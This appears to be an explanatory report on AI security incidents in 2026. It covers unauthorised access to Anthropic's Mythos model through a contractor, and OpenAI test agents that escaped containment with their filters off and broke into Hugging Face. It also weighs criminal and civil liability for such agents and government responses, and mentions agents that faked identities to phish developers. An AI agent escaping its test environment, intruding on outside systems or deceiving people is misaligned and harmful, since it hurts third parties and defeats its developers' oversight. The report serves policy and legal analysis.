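A small group used Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (Tom's Hardware), relaying a Bloomberg report, traces the access to a worker at an Anthropic contractor. The worker combined permissions they already had with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The worker's colleagues then got access too.

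The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, and not for security work. That limits the harm but is little reassurance about the controls, because a criminal group with the same access could have used the model very differently.

The incident is evidence that checking customers is not enough when contractors can also reach the model. Gated release still lets Anthropic shut out an unauthorised user, because the model runs on its own servers. That would not be possible with an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after people have copied it.

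### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, its staff had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code to an AI model, but commercial models' safeguards blocked them. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Schneier quotes the company as saying that open-weight models helped it decipher most of the code the agents had encrypted.

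Hugging Face complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy," according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI had switched off its own models' filters for the test, while similar filters stopped Hugging Face from studying the resulting attack. Running a model locally also let Hugging Face avoid sending sensitive records to another company during the attack.

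Verification schemes solve this problem only for organisations that join before they need help. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's system in less than 13 hours. Developers could offer a faster emergency route, or encourage likely victims to register in advance.

The case also shows that restricting commercial models has a drawback even when an open-weight alternative exists. GLM 5.2 was good enough for this investigation, but it might not be for the next one. Attackers can also download open-weight models as easily as defenders can.

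### Testing a copy and touching a live system

The photo viewer and the clinic's website described earlier differ legally as well as in the kind of flaw they contain. A researcher can install the photo viewer on a disconnected computer and crash it as often as necessary. Licence terms may limit what people do with commercial software, but the researcher has not entered anyone else's computer.

The clinic's website runs on the clinic's own machines. A researcher who logs in as one patient and opens another's results has reached private data on a live system, and good intentions do not give the researcher permission to do so. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access allowed, according to a Lawfare discussion of companies that want to hack back at their attackers.

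British law raises the same difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) warns that laws against malicious hackers may not distinguish between defensive and offensive intrusions. An organisation that breaks in for a good reason would have to hope prosecutors choose not to charge it. The law firm adds that a criminal could pretend to be a defender.

Developers can therefore avoid most of the legal risk of searching for flaws simply by working on offline copies. To test live systems, they need the owner's permission and a clear scope. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams with Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance.

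### Who is liable when an agent attacks a live system

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that what OpenAI's agents did would have been a crime if a person had knowingly done it. It is harder to say who is responsible when nobody told the agent to do it.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a criminal case is possible, because a company may be reckless if it removes a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit flaws and leaves it connected to outside networks. They cite the conviction over the Morris worm, whose author did not direct its spread, and a 2021 case in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over unintended damage from a remote software update.

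Their argument has a gap. The part of the CFAA they rely on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage, so the access must be intentional even if the damage is not. Porsche meant to reach its customers' cars, and the worm's author meant to release it, but OpenAI did not mean its agents to reach Hugging Face. To apply it to OpenAI, a court would have to treat the agents' intentions as the company's, or find that someone at OpenAI knew enough about what would happen.

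Ryan Calo, a law professor, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In comments relayed by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, he explains a company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. But he thinks it is now easier to show that someone could have foreseen such an attack. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were scanning its network and let the test continue, and a claimant would probably use this as evidence.

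Civil claims don't all require proof of intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* describes negligence as the most likely basis for a claim. The claimant would argue that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Possible claimants include the company the agent attacked, its customers and its shareholders. They could also sue whoever deployed the agent, and the defendants could then sue each other. In Irregular's tests, for example, the developer and the testing company might each blame the other for the open internet connection.

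A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the claim is under California's computer crime law, which covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. So the group may still have to prove what OpenAI knew, even though OpenAI can't blame the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely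 without merit". Hugging Face's chief executive said in August that he had no plans to sue.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, mostly avoids the question of intent. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. It wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major developer faces. That is partly true of the incidents, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had them too, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

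Getting evidence is another problem for anyone who sues. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, points out that the company that caused an incident usually holds the main record of it, and may not look at that record until something else prompts it to. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with redacted documents and "just a smattering of publicly available information".

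Liability could still make testing safer before any court decides a case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that companies have a financial reason to prevent harm if they expect to pay for it. Liability could also make companies more reluctant to look for incidents or admit them, so it probably works best alongside a duty to report.

### Official positions in 2026

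The US government is cooperating with developers and has not required them to do defensive work. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It also directed them to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government can then help choose those partners.

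That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences for new models, so developers keep the final decision about whether to search for flaws and when to release a model. The government's help in choosing partners partly answers the complaint that private companies have too much power, but it brings politics into the choice. CPO Magazine reports that Anthropic remained on a federal blacklist while the NSA and CISA were reportedly using Mythos.

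The order also prioritises prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. It does not specify whether that includes a developer whose agent breaks in by accident. Schneier argues that an attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, which suggests the answer may depend on whose model it is.

States have gone further on liability than on reporting. California's law on the most advanced AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running in July. A developer could therefore break into another company during a test and have no duty under that law to tell the state. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a legal briefing from September, lists new state and private schemes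 for sharing information about flaws, which is different from admitting an attack.

In Britain, unauthorised access is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if a person intended it. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law for companies that release a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness. The government has a direct interest in whether that gap exists because AISI's agents targeted real people. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately respond when asked whether anyone had contacted the police.
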